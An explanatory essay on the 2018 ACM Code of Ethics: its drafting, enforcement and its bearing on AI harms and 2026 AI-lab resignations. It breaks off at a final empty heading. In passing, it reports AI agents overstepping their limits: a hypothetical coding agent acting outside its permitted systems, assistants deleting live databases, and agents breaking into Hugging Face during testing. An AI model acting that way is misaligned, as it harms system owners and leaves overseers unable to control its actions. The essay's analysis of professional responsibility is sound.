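# The 2018 ACM Code of Ethics and professional responsibility for AI harms

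## What is the ACM Code of Ethics, and how was it rewritten in 2018?

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the Code) sets out ethical principles for people who work in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, researchers and students, publishes the Code and adopted the current text in June 2018, replacing one from 1992. The Code has 25 one-sentence principles, such as "Avoid harm" and "Respect privacy", each with guidance, usually a few paragraphs long, on what it means in practice.

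ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries at the time, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, which carried ACM's news release. ACM expects all of them to abide by the Code. But membership is voluntary, and computing work generally requires no licence. Unlike a hospital, which cannot employ a surgeon who has lost the right to practise, a software company can employ a programmer whom ACM has expelled, and may never hear of the expulsion.

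This makes the Code a little unusual among professional codes. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, who wrote the 1992 version, explain that professional associations historically used codes to establish their status as a profession, or to regulate their members and so convince the public that the profession deserved to govern itself. A code and an ethics review board were supposed to deter misconduct. ACM has no licence to withdraw, so it has few ways to deter misconduct, and for several decades it has put more emphasis on teaching and on helping with difficult decisions.

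### The earlier codes

ACM's codes date back to its 1966 Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing, which it keeps in an archive with the 1972 Code of Professional Conduct and the 1992 code. The 1992 code made the biggest change of approach before 2018. According to *Making a Positive Impact* in Communications of the ACM, the previous code served mainly to monitor members' behavior, and it contained rules that mandated particular technologies, which could go out of date. The 1992 drafters instead wrote broad ethical aspirations and put education ahead of monitoring. Such a code is called aspirational because it states goals to strive for and leaves their application to judgment.

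ACM (1992) phrased its 24 "imperatives" as personal promises, under headings such as "As an ACM member I will". It also conceded that adherence to a code of ethics "is largely a voluntary matter".

### Three drafts in public

By 2016 that text was almost a quarter of a century old. It dated from a time when the Web was new and most computers stayed in one place. Computers had since been built into pacemakers and insulin pumps, and they were used to decide who gets a tax audit or a heart transplant. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE), which advises members on the Code, reported that many of the questions it had received in the last few years concerned artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics.

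The ACM Council, which governs the association, assigned COPE to update the code. COPE set up an international task force under Don Gotterbarn, a professor emeritus at East Tennessee State University who had also worked on the 1992 code. The task force published Draft 1 in the December 2016 issue of ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, with the suggested additions underlined. Draft 2 followed in 2017 and Draft 3 in January 2018. Readers could comment on a discussion website, by email, or at workshops and focus groups at two academic conferences, ETHICOMP and SIGCSE. In the last round, ACM members could also answer an online survey about individual principles, and ACM (2017) printed Drafts 2 and 3 side by side. Comments closed on 10 February 2018. The Council adopted the final text on 22 June, and ACM (2018) announced it on 17 July.

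The drafters changed the code in response to the consultation. Draft 1 had added the word "unfairly" to the old principle "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", because to discriminate can simply mean to judge. Commenters thought this made the principle worse and could give people a loophole to justify unfair treatment. Draft 2 went back to the 1992 wording, as the task force explained in Communications of the ACM. Draft 1 had also merged two principles about copyright and credit into one on "intellectual property rights". Critics on several sides of the intellectual property debate objected, and the drafters settled on a simpler idea, respect for the work that goes into creating something.

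Many commenters also asked for principles specific to cyber security or artificial intelligence, which the task force generally declined to add. It replied that a general code should not single out technologies, that the right conduct already follows from the general principles, and that supporting materials are far easier to change than the Code. However, Draft 3 added a principle on security, and the adopted text mentions machine learning in one sentence of guidance.

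The most important addition, present from Draft 1, was what drafters of such codes call a paramountcy clause, a rule about what takes priority when principles conflict. The ACM clause gives priority to the public good. The 1992 text had offered only "thoughtful consideration of fundamental principles" for resolving such conflicts. Draft 1 made the public good "a central concern" of professional work, and the final version strengthened this to "the central concern".

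### Whom the Code addresses

ACM (2018) has four sections. Section 1 sets out general ethical principles on matters such as harm, honesty, discrimination and privacy, and the rest of the Code builds on them. Section 2 covers professional responsibilities such as the quality of work, competence, risk evaluation and security. Section 3 is for leaders, defined broadly as anyone in an organization or group "who has influence, educational responsibilities, or managerial responsibilities", so a senior engineer with no direct reports could well qualify. Section 4 has two principles on compliance.

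Sections 1 to 3 now apply to all computing professionals, whether or not they belong to ACM. Commenters on Draft 1 had complained that they could not tell whom the Code was for, since some passages seemed to concern everyone in computing, some only ACM members, and a few only those members who were also computing professionals. In Draft 2, the task force replaced "As an ACM member I will" with "A computing professional should" and interpreted "computing professional" very broadly. The adopted preamble includes students, instructors, "influencers" and anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way". The drafters reasoned that computing is now everywhere, that many people enter it from non-standard backgrounds, and that guidance can be extended to more people without weakening it.

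ACM can enforce the Code only against its own members and at its own events, so the task force limited enforcement to those and moved the procedures into separate documents. The Code therefore covers far more people than ACM can discipline. For example, the principles apply to an engineer at an AI company who has never joined ACM, but ACM can do almost nothing if the engineer ignores them.

### What changed between 1992 and 2018

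The 2018 code keeps much of the 1992 version, including its first principle, "Contribute to society and human well-being", to which it adds "acknowledging that all people are stakeholders in computing". The 1992 guidance on harm listed the people to protect as users, the general public, employees and employers. The added clause reflects the assumption that computing affects nearly everyone, including people who never use the system in question.

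Under the guidance to the same principle, professionals should now also give "increased attention and priority" to the needs of "those less advantaged" when the interests of different groups conflict. The 1992 code had no equivalent. The task force took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off. Drafts 2 and 3 followed Rawls more closely, using the phrase "least advantaged". The final wording is looser and probably easier to apply, since a developer can often tell which of two groups is worse off without knowing who in society is worst off.

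The 1992 code addressed security mostly by prohibiting break-ins, with principle 2.8 allowing access to computing resources "only when authorized to do so". The new principle 2.9 requires the people who build systems to make them "robustly and usably secure". It includes "usably" because security features don't protect people who cannot or will not use them. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the guidance says that "the best option may be to not implement the system". This is one of the few places where the Code raises the option of not building something. Gotterbarn made the same point publicly in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), saying that professionals should ask whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that the Code's answer is no.

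Principle 3.6, on retiring systems, is also new. It began in Draft 3 as "Retire legacy systems with care", after commenters pointed out that companies sometimes have to stop supporting old software that people still depend on. Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* notes that these people often live in the developing world or in poorer areas. The final version also covers modifications, such as removing a feature or changing an interface. Under the principle, leaders should look for alternatives first, and users should hear about the risks long before support ends.

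Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of "the infrastructure of society", such as those used in commerce, government, healthcare or education. Leaders whose organizations develop such systems must set policies for fair access and keep monitoring how much society relies on the system, because their responsibilities grow with that reliance. The drafters also strengthened the duty that applies where no standard of care exists, from "there may be a duty to develop one" in Draft 1 to computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed" in the adopted text. This may be the most consequential of the new principles for AI, since a chatbot can go from a novelty to something schools and hospitals depend on in a couple of years, without its developer ever deciding that it should.

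### Enforcement

Under the 1992 code, ACM's only penalty was to terminate the membership of someone who engaged in "gross misconduct". The 2018 drafters wanted the response to fit the seriousness of the violation, so principle 4.2 now refers to "remedial action" under a separate enforcement policy. Members who recognize a breach "should consider" reporting it.

Under ACM's procedures as of August 2022, individuals may file a complaint about a member of ACM or one of its special interest groups, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of COPE, who can also open a case without a complaint, decides whether the matter falls within the policy. If it does, the chair and ACM's chief executive may offer the accused member a remedy immediately, or the chief executive's designees conduct an inquiry using interviews and documents. The chair then decides, in consultation with the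 chief executive, whether the member violated the Code and, if so, recommends a sanction.

A member who disagrees can have a hearing before the ACM Council or, if the chair offers it, before three Council members whom ACM picks at random. The Council has to find it more likely than not that the violation occurred, and three-fourths of all its members must vote for any sanction. Crick (2026), in *New role*, puts the Council at 16 members, which would mean twelve votes. The possible sanctions are:

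- a letter of admonishment, counseling or community service
- a temporary ban from conferences or from volunteering for ACM
- a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications
- suspension or expulsion

COPE finished updating this policy in March 2024, so some steps may have changed. ACM's president used to decide appeals alone, but an Appeals Committee now decides them and requires new material or other substantive information.

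Two features of the 2022 procedures would make a complaint about a harmful AI system difficult. Complaints are due within 180 days of the violation, but the damage from a system may come to light much later, although the chair can accept late complaints. The chair and the chief executive may also decline any case in which another organization "has a more substantial interest", or which is already the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation. A serious accident with a commercial AI product would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

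ACM has published little about how it enforces the Code. Communications of the ACM reported in early 2023 that ACM had received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM also received 10 to 15 harassment complaints a year under a separate policy. It releases much more about misconduct in publishing. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints between fiscal years 2017 and 2025 and describes sample cases. In one, undergraduates used generative tools to make a list of citations and did not check it, and ACM barred their professor from its venues for a year.

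ACM has published no case in which it sanctioned, or even investigated, anyone over harm from a deployed AI system. It keeps its proceedings confidential, so such a case could exist, but there cannot have been many, because ACM receives at most five investigable complaints a year.

### Since 2018

As of December 2026, the 2018 text is still current, and ACM has announced no amendment or revision. Its recent efforts have gone into promoting the Code and widening its reach. In February 2023 its president, Yannis Ioannidis, described in Communications of the ACM a task force that would familiarize the community with the Code and investigate how a text for individuals might become relevant to companies. In his re-election statement, ACM's *Candidate for President* (2024), he said the aim was to "Actionalize the Code principles" and that his task forces were at various stages of development.

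Wolf (2024), in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (COPE), notes that the International Federation for Information Processing, a worldwide umbrella body for computing societies, had adopted the Code as its own. Wolf also lists two explorations that began in June 2023 and were continuing a year later, one on applying the Code to people outside ACM and one on the Code's role in AI ethics. COPE had spent $5,000 on each.

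## What does the Code ask of people whose AI system may cause harm?

Most of the Code's guidance on harmful systems is in Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", and Principle 2.5, which covers evaluating systems and their risks. Principle 1.2 applies to all computing work, and 2.5 contains the Code's only sentence about machine learning.

### What counts as harm

ACM defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples are injuring people physically or mentally, destroying or disclosing information, and damaging property, reputations or the environment, in each case without justification. The definition also covers unintended harm. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* gives the example of software that predicted loan defaults and turned out to be biased against people who wanted longer loans or lived in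 particular areas.

Many commenters on Draft 1 wanted precise definitions of "harm" and "public good". Communications of the ACM reported that the task force refused because social values change and because a competent professional should be able to reason about such terms. The task force also thought that precise definitions would turn the Code into something like an algorithm for producing the required action.

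Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, objects that the Code's definition of harm covers any negative consequence, while its examples cover only unjustified ones. A company could therefore argue that a consequence it considers justified is not harm. Becker asks who decides what is justified, and by what standard.

### Intended harm and the military objection

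Under the Code, people responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it "as much as possible". When harm is "an intentional part of the system", they must ensure that it is ethically justified. In both cases, they must minimize all harm.

The drafters added the sentence allowing intentional harm because of military and police work. Draft 1 still prohibited using computing in ways that harm users, the general public or any other stakeholder, which taken literally rules out weapons. Østvold, a reader in Oslo, had interpreted the 1992 code in much the same way. In a letter to ACM's magazine about lethal autonomous weapons, he urged members to reread the code's first two imperatives and consider whether they should be working "on any kind of weapon".

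The task force dropped the prohibition in Draft 2, reasoning that causing harm is sometimes ethical, as in self-defense or a just war. Some respondents still thought the principle was inconsistent with military work and law enforcement, where engineers design some systems partly to cause harm. The task force then added the sentence on intentional harm to Draft 3. In a footnote to its comparison of the drafts, ACM explained that the sentence was meant to clarify that the Code does not prohibit working in the defense industry.

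Draft 3 of principle 1.2 required professionals to minimize only unintended harm, which was a fairly serious mistake. Becker imagines a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. The draft gave the team no reason to prefer the first, since the deaths from the second would be intended. The adopted text fixed this by adding "ensure that all harm is minimized". Becker had criticized the omission on Twitter but does not know whether that led to the change. The paper dates the Twitter thread to June 2018 in a footnote and to July in its reference list. If July is correct, the thread came too late to affect the text, which the ACM Council had already adopted.

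Two of Becker's other criticisms still apply. Ethicists who permit harmful side effects usually require that the good outweigh the harm, and Principle 1.2 has no such requirement. It also lets developers decide for themselves that a harm is justified, whereas researchers need an ethics board's approval to run risky experiments on people. The lack of outside approval is probably the bigger problem for AI, because the company that judges the harm usually profits from the release. Principle 2.4 calls for review by peers and stakeholders "whenever appropriate", but it lets developers decide when that is.

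ACM's teaching cases suggest that the allowance for defense work is limited. ACM's *Case Study* on automated weaponry describes a fictional contractor, Q Industries, whose crowd-monitoring vehicles use facial recognition to detect people who may be a threat. The company adds automated tear gas and pepper spray, and later agrees to secret requests from governments for lethal versions. ACM concludes that Q violated 1.2, partly because even the non-lethal weapons could hurt innocent people without due process, and that it failed to take extraordinary care with machine learning. In a classroom exercise in ACM's booklet, a programmer, Pat, writes careless targeting code for a "cave buster bomb". Pat reasons that the blast is 1,000 meters wide anyway and that 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students search the Code for what Pat has overlooked.

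### Reporting a risk

Principle 1.2 also obliges computing professionals to report signs that a system could do harm. Drafts 1 and 2 limited this duty to the workplace and to "serious personal or social harm", and Draft 3 removed both limits. If leaders do not act on a report, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", and the words "may be" leave that decision to the individual.

In their talk *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, COPE leaders Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) recommend starting with "internal whistleblowing", where staff can raise concerns inside the company without retribution. They contrast the "Moral Bailout", who quietly resigns or does the bad deed, with the "Moral Hero", who leads the public outrage. Most people have options between these, such as asking whether the company would be sued if somebody found out.

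The guidance also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". For example, a false alarm could damage a colleague's reputation or delay a useful product. Professionals should therefore "carefully assess relevant aspects of the situation" before they report. Draft 3 told them to "thoroughly assess all relevant aspects", which hardly anyone could do for a large AI model, so the final wording is more realistic. But it is unclear whether a good-faith report that turns out to be wrong counts as "misguided".

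Reporting can also conflict with principle 1.7, "Honor confidentiality". The guidance lists trade secrets and research data among the things to protect, which would cover most of an AI company's internal test results. It makes an exception for evidence that someone has violated the law, the organization's regulations or the Code. Even then, professionals should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", after considering whether doing so is consistent with the Code.

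This exception is wider than it looks, because it includes violations of the Code itself. If a manager conceals a major risk that principle 2.5 requires people to report, documents proving the concealment are evidence of a violation. In the Q Industries case, several engineers resigned and planned to speak out publicly, and ACM judges that breaking their confidentiality agreements would be ethically justified. That seems to go further than principle 1.7, since the general public isn't obviously an "appropriate authority". But the Code offers whistleblowers at most moral support, not legal protection, and ACM also considers Q's lawsuit against the engineers justified because principle 2.3 requires people who break a rule for ethical reasons to accept the consequences.

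### How machine learning got into principle 2.5

Under Principle 2.5, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The clause allows a company to release an unpredictable system as long as it keeps reassessing the risks, and sets no limit on how large those risks can be.

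The Code does not define extraordinary care either, although a case in ACM's booklet gives some idea of what falls short. The makers of Blocker Plus, a fictional internet filter for schools and libraries, use machine learning to classify content and keep training the filter on user feedback. Activist groups exploit the feedback, and the filter starts to block pages about vaccination, climate change and gay and lesbian marriage. ACM concludes that the system called for extraordinary care and should have had better protection against deliberate misuse, but does not specify how much protection would have been enough.

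The clause changed considerably between drafts:

| Version | Systems that need "extraordinary care" | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, December 2016 | No such clause | Signs of danger "must be reported" |
| Draft 2, 2017 | "self-changing systems" | Signs of danger "should be reported" |
| Draft 3, January 2018 | "self-changing systems" | Issues that might result in major risk "should be reported" |
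| Adopted text, June 2018 | "machine learning systems" | Such issues "must be reported to appropriate parties" |

When the task force declined to name artificial intelligence in Draft 2, it gave the example that Principle 2.5 already required people working in AI to analyze the potential impacts of "self-mutating code". Commenters then complained that the Code did not address systems that learn. The task force agreed, as Communications of the ACM reported with Draft 3, but still preferred wording that covered them implicitly.

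The words "machine learning" were therefore added after the last public draft, between January and 22 June 2018. The task force's articles on the drafts do not explain the reversal, because the last one accompanied Draft 3.

The new wording matters because developers often train a model once and then release it in a fixed form. Such a model is certainly a machine learning system, but it is arguably not "self-changing", since it stays the same until they update it.

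### "Should" and "must"

The drafters preferred "should" almost everywhere. By their count, Draft 3 used it 76 times and "must" only three times, although they missed a fourth "must" in principle 3.6. They preferred "should" partly because the Code is aspirational and partly because its principles can conflict. For example, an engineer may be unable to warn the people at risk without disclosing confidential test results. If the Code used "must" for both confidentiality and warning, the engineer would violate it either way, even with an excellent justification. With "should", the engineer can explain why one principle took priority.

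The adopted text uses "must" five times. Principle 2.3 uses it twice, requiring professionals to obey rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to, and to accept responsibility if they break one. The other three uses require them to report issues that might result in major risk (2.5), to disclose a lack of expertise (2.6), and to take extraordinary precautions when disrupting malicious systems without authorization (2.8).

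Reporting a major risk is one of the firmest duties in the Code, and it should normally take priority over confidentiality, which is only a "should". The Code also uses "should" for taking extraordinary care and for not deploying a system whose risks nobody reassesses. It does not define the "appropriate parties" to whom a major risk must be reported. Draft 2 referred to people with the opportunity or responsibility to resolve the danger, which suggests that telling a manager could be enough.

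### Where no standard exists

Under the Code, professionals should avoid unintended harm by following "generally accepted best practices" unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Becker considers this much too low a standard, given how machine learning has reinforced racial bias and gender inequality. For new kinds of AI systems, there may also be no accepted practice to follow.

Principle 3.7 partly fills this gap by establishing a duty to ensure that missing standards of care are developed. It covers infrastructure, so it applies more clearly to a widely used AI assistant than to a prototype. It sets no deadline and does not require a company to delay a release until a standard exists.

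Principle 2.9 says that when misuse is predictable, not building the system "may be" the best option, a line added after Draft 3. Developers have to judge when it is. A strict rule would prohibit nearly all general-purpose chatbots, because some misuse of them is always predictable.

### An invented case

ACM recommends a four-step method called CARE (Consider, Analyze, Review, Evaluate) for applying the Code. The questions in the 2018 booklet are mostly about decisions people have already made. ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021) rewrites them for decisions not yet made, which better suits the hypothetical case below.

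A company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on customers' computers. Customers specify which systems it may use. An engineer finds that the agent acted outside those systems in 3 of 10,000 test runs. The company expects a million runs a day, so the same rate would mean about 300 such runs a day. The manager wants to release it anyway.

The first step is to consider who might be affected. This includes the customers, but also the owners of any other systems the agent enters, who never gave their consent. ACM also suggests asking which details need clarifying. For example, the agent may have read a harmless file in all three runs, or it may have deleted a database. Three events are also very few to base an estimate on. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 880 events a day, even assuming that customers use the agent as the testers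 did.

Next, the engineer analyzes the situation using the Code. Nobody intends the agent to leave its permitted systems, so under 1.2 the harm is unintended, even though the company now expects it. The company has to minimize the harm whether or not it is intended. Because the agent uses machine learning, 2.5 calls for extraordinary care. Principle 1.3 requires full disclosure of the system's limitations to the appropriate parties, which surely include customers who rely on the restrictions. Principle 2.8 forbids people to enter others' systems without a reasonable belief that they have authorization, or a compelling belief that doing so serves the public good. This principle is written for people rather than AI agents, but a company that knowingly releases an agent that enters others' systems without authorization could hardly claim to respect it.

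The company has options besides releasing the agent or canceling it. It could enforce the restrictions outside the agent, so that the operating system blocks an attempt to leave. It could require a person to approve risky actions. Or it could start with 10,000 runs a day, which at the measured rate would produce about three events a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

The last step is to evaluate which option is best and decide how to monitor the results. A small release with the restrictions enforced from outside looks much better than an immediate full release, because it protects people who have no say in the decision and only delays the company. The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop, although neither the Code nor the CARE questions give a numerical threshold.

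Under the Code, the engineer has to report the finding, even if the manager would rather not hear it. The company cannot tell customers that the agent always stays within its permitted systems, and it should not release the agent without a plan for reassessing the risks. If the manager insists on a full release, the engineer can refuse to work on it, because 2.6 makes the professional's own ethical judgment "the final guide" on whether to take part.

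The Code makes the public good paramount but provides no way to calculate it, so whether 300 events a day are acceptable is a matter of judgment. If the events are trivial and the agent fixes thousands of security flaws a day, a full release might serve the public good. If even one event a day could shut down a hospital's computers, a full release clearly would not.

It is also hard to tell what the engineer should do if the manager releases the agent anyway. The right next step is probably to go to the company's security team or senior executives, because they have the power to stop the release. If they refuse too, whistleblowing "may be necessary", and 1.7 allows the engineer to give evidence of a violation to appropriate authorities. But the engineer would have to decide which authority is appropriate, and whether three test runs are enough evidence to risk a lawsuit.

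## Does the Code oblige computing professionals to act on AI risk?

Many people who work in AI have a less definite worry than the engineer with the coding agent, who had test results to report. Nothing in their own work has failed, but they think the technology could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Whether the Code obliges them to act depends on what it requires of individuals, whether it also binds ACM as an organization, and whether it covers disasters that may never happen.

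The Code covers AI disasters, and it gives individuals duties to investigate, report and be honest about them. It does not oblige anyone to resign or to take up AI safety research. The case that ACM itself has a duty is much weaker, because the Code addresses people rather than organizations.

### What individuals owe the public

The best argument for a broad duty comes from principle 1.1, which affirms that computing professionals have an obligation, "both individually and collectively", to use their skills for the benefit of society. Those four words appear in the announcement Help Net Security carried but not in Draft 3, so the task force added them after the last public consultation. The guidance also makes minimizing threats to health and safety an essential aim. Since the public good is paramount, a release date or a salary cannot outweigh it. On this reading, people violate the Code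 if they believe their work endangers the public and carry on exactly as before, even if they break no specific rule.

Principle 2.7 adds a duty to help the public understand computing, including the impacts and vulnerabilities of computer systems. A researcher who tells friends that AI could be disastrous but only praises it in public probably falls short of this duty. The duty is loose, because it applies "as appropriate to the context and one's abilities". Principle 2.5 also calls for objective evaluations, so professionals should neither exaggerate a risk nor play it down.

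The argument against a broad duty is that the Code leaves nearly everything to judgment. Its preamble states that it "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and it sets no threshold for risk. Two conscientious engineers could apply its principles to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions about whether to stay in their jobs.

The drafters also weakened the preamble. In Draft 3, computing professionals "must always support the public good", and the task force singled out this "must" as a reminder of what is paramount. In the adopted version, they instead "should reflect upon the wider impacts of their work, consistently supporting the public good", and it is hard to show that somebody has failed to reflect.

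Some respondents to the second draft thought the term "public good" was "so vague as to be meaningless", according to Communications of the ACM, and wanted the Code to recognize that there are many different societies. The task force agreed that the term was very broad, but considered it more practical for a global code than writing for only a few societies, trying to list all the relevant ones, or not mentioning society at all. It explained that "the public" means everyone affected. It also argued that people share a broad sense of good and evil that a code can appeal to, even though they may differ about what is good in a particular situation.

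This reply works better for cultural differences than for AI. Societies disagree about privacy, but hardly anyone thinks human extinction would be good. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a careful company should build a dangerous technology before a careless one does, and a shared sense of good and evil doesn't resolve either disagreement.

### Disasters that may never happen

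The Code does not limit harm to likely or imminent events. Principle 2.5 covers "potential risks", and under 1.2 professionals should analyze the "emergent properties of systems", meaning behavior that nobody designed into any single part. Risk normally combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In a population of about eight billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths, so even a small chance of extinction should count as a "major risk" that professionals must report.

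One objection is that focusing on extinction diverts attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* raised this objection in 2023 to a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The article said the statement seemed "intent on drowning out other priorities", such as racial bias in facial recognition and the exploitation of workers who help build AI systems. It also argues that predictions of a frightening future are useful to people with money in AI because they create urgency.

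The Code partly supports this objection because it prioritizes the needs of the less advantaged, who often bear the present harms. But it does not require professionals to choose between addressing those harms and addressing AI risk. An engineer who knows of a biased system and a dangerous one should report both.

People who apply the Code to AI can easily consider only present harms. Graham Lee, a software engineer, discusses principles 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 in *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation* (2026). Lee thinks that AI has helped cyberattackers much more than defenders, and that coding assistants that delete a company's live database cause "unjustified destruction of information", in the words of 1.2. In Lee's view, companies should have foreseen this, and telling users in small print to check the output looks like lip service. Lee doubts that the leading AI companies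 all contribute to human well-being, but does not discuss loss of control or extinction.

Lee also considers how to respond to a violation. If AI companies are pursuing growth regardless of the harm to the environment, Lee would accept a moratorium until they have a sustainability plan, but not a worldwide ban or a complete withdrawal from the technology, because society would lose all of its benefits. That argument is reasonable for harm that a better plan can reduce, but much less convincing for extinction, which would take away the benefits too.

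A more serious weakness is that the reassessment required by principle 2.5 works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. It also assumes that the danger begins with use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Reassessing a system in use does not address harm it causes while its developer is still testing it.

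### The resignations of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two people at leading AI companies acted on such worries. One was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, said he was leaving the industry, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected that researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and argued that private companies should not be deciding this alone.

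Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. Coxon's posts drew 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count. By 14 September the United Nations was calling for "urgent action" on AI (AFP, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

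David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need the rigor of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

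Robinson's criticism also applies to principle 2.5, which permits much the same approach. If Robinson is right, a company could follow that principle faithfully and still be too careless.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged other safety-minded staff to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The Code leaves such decisions to the professional's own ethical judgment, so it supports both Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's to stay. It also requires people responsible for unintended harm to mitigate it, and a researcher who leaves may give up the best chance to do so. The usual reason for staying, that somebody worse would take over, is legitimate under a code that puts the public good first. But it is also very convenient for the person who gives it, and almost anyone at any AI company could give it.

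The Code is clearer about candor. Hubinger's statement is a good example of what principles 1.3 and 2.7 call for, because it made public a limitation that an employer might have preferred to keep quiet.

In the statements that Stanciuc, Bot Mutiny and The News International quote, neither Coxon nor Robinson refers to the ACM Code or any other professional code. This is weak evidence about their motives, since people can decide that something is wrong without consulting a code. But if a code had real influence in the industry, accusing the companies of violating it would have been natural. Robinson instead compared AI with nuclear power, where regulators can shut a plant down.

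### Vardi's change of mind

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, has argued about the profession's responsibility in that magazine for longer than most. He started out as a skeptic. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, published in January 2019, he argued that computing had a public policy crisis, not an ethics crisis. He compared computing with the car, where safer vehicles, safer roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws had brought down the death rate and ethics training for drivers had not. In his view, internet companies that profit from personal data were doing something legal and lucrative, and it was unreasonable to expect them to stop because of ethical qualms.

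By March 2022, ACM had begun to require anyone nominating or endorsing a candidate for its awards to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not violated the Code. That month, in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, Vardi asked how this requirement applies to executives and technical leaders, given that several large companies have, in his view, a legal but unethical business model. He noted that Google supports the $1 million prize that comes with the Turing Award, ACM's highest honor. One ACM conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, had suspended Google's sponsorship after the company's disputes with two of its AI ethics researchers, but Vardi had seen practically no serious discussion elsewhere in ACM.

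The attestation matters because it is a kind of sanction that requires no complaint or hearing. If ACM took it literally, a scientist who led the release of a harmful AI system could become ineligible for a Turing Award. Vardi did not propose a test for deciding such cases.

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, Vardi published *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* According to its summary in Communications of the ACM, people should stop talking about "Responsible AI" and computing professionals should accept responsibility now, "starting with ACM!" A year later, *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, also in Communications of the ACM, discussed a survey in which thousands of AI researchers expressed concern about the field's direction, including the risk of extinction. Vardi searched the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for the word "risk" and found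 only a warning that some submissions "risk being removed without consideration". He granted that the conference has its own ethics code and review. But he argued that no single researcher or conference can deal with such concerns, any more than individuals can deal with climate change, and he wanted a professional society to convene the whole AI community.

Readers of that column were divided. Norberto Patrignani, a member of COPE, agreed with it and offered to help restart Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had dissolved in 2013. Another reader raised objections that have since become much less convincing, saying that AI still fell short of what had been promised and that chatbots only imitate conversation, as the Eliza program did in the 1960s.

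In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published at the end of 2024, Vardi reversed his 2019 position. He still wanted laws, but now thought there was an ethics crisis too, because employees of large technology companies did not seem to be asking themselves whether their work supports the public good. Most people would agree that working for a tobacco company is unethical, but Vardi's answer for technology companies was "It depends." His example was Uber under its founder, Travis Kalanick, where many employees knew of misconduct and stayed. A whistleblower leaked the company's files only in 2022.

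The two positions are more compatible than the title suggests. Laws take years to pass, and in the meantime somebody has to decide whether to build the system. Vardi's evidence about employees is mostly an impression. Coxon and Robinson did ask the hard question, though they are two people in a large industry.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, put more faith in these employees and their bargaining power. His essay *Tech Workers Versus Enshittification*, in the same magazine in November 2025, does not mention Vardi. According to Slashdot's *To Fight Business 'Enshittification', Cory Doctorow Urges Tech Workers*, Doctorow credits technology workers with keeping their companies from behaving much worse, because people who could find a better job the same day could defy a manager. He wants them to join unions. The Code tells individuals to refuse unethical work, but it does nothing to protect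 their livelihoods if they do.

### Does the duty extend to ACM?

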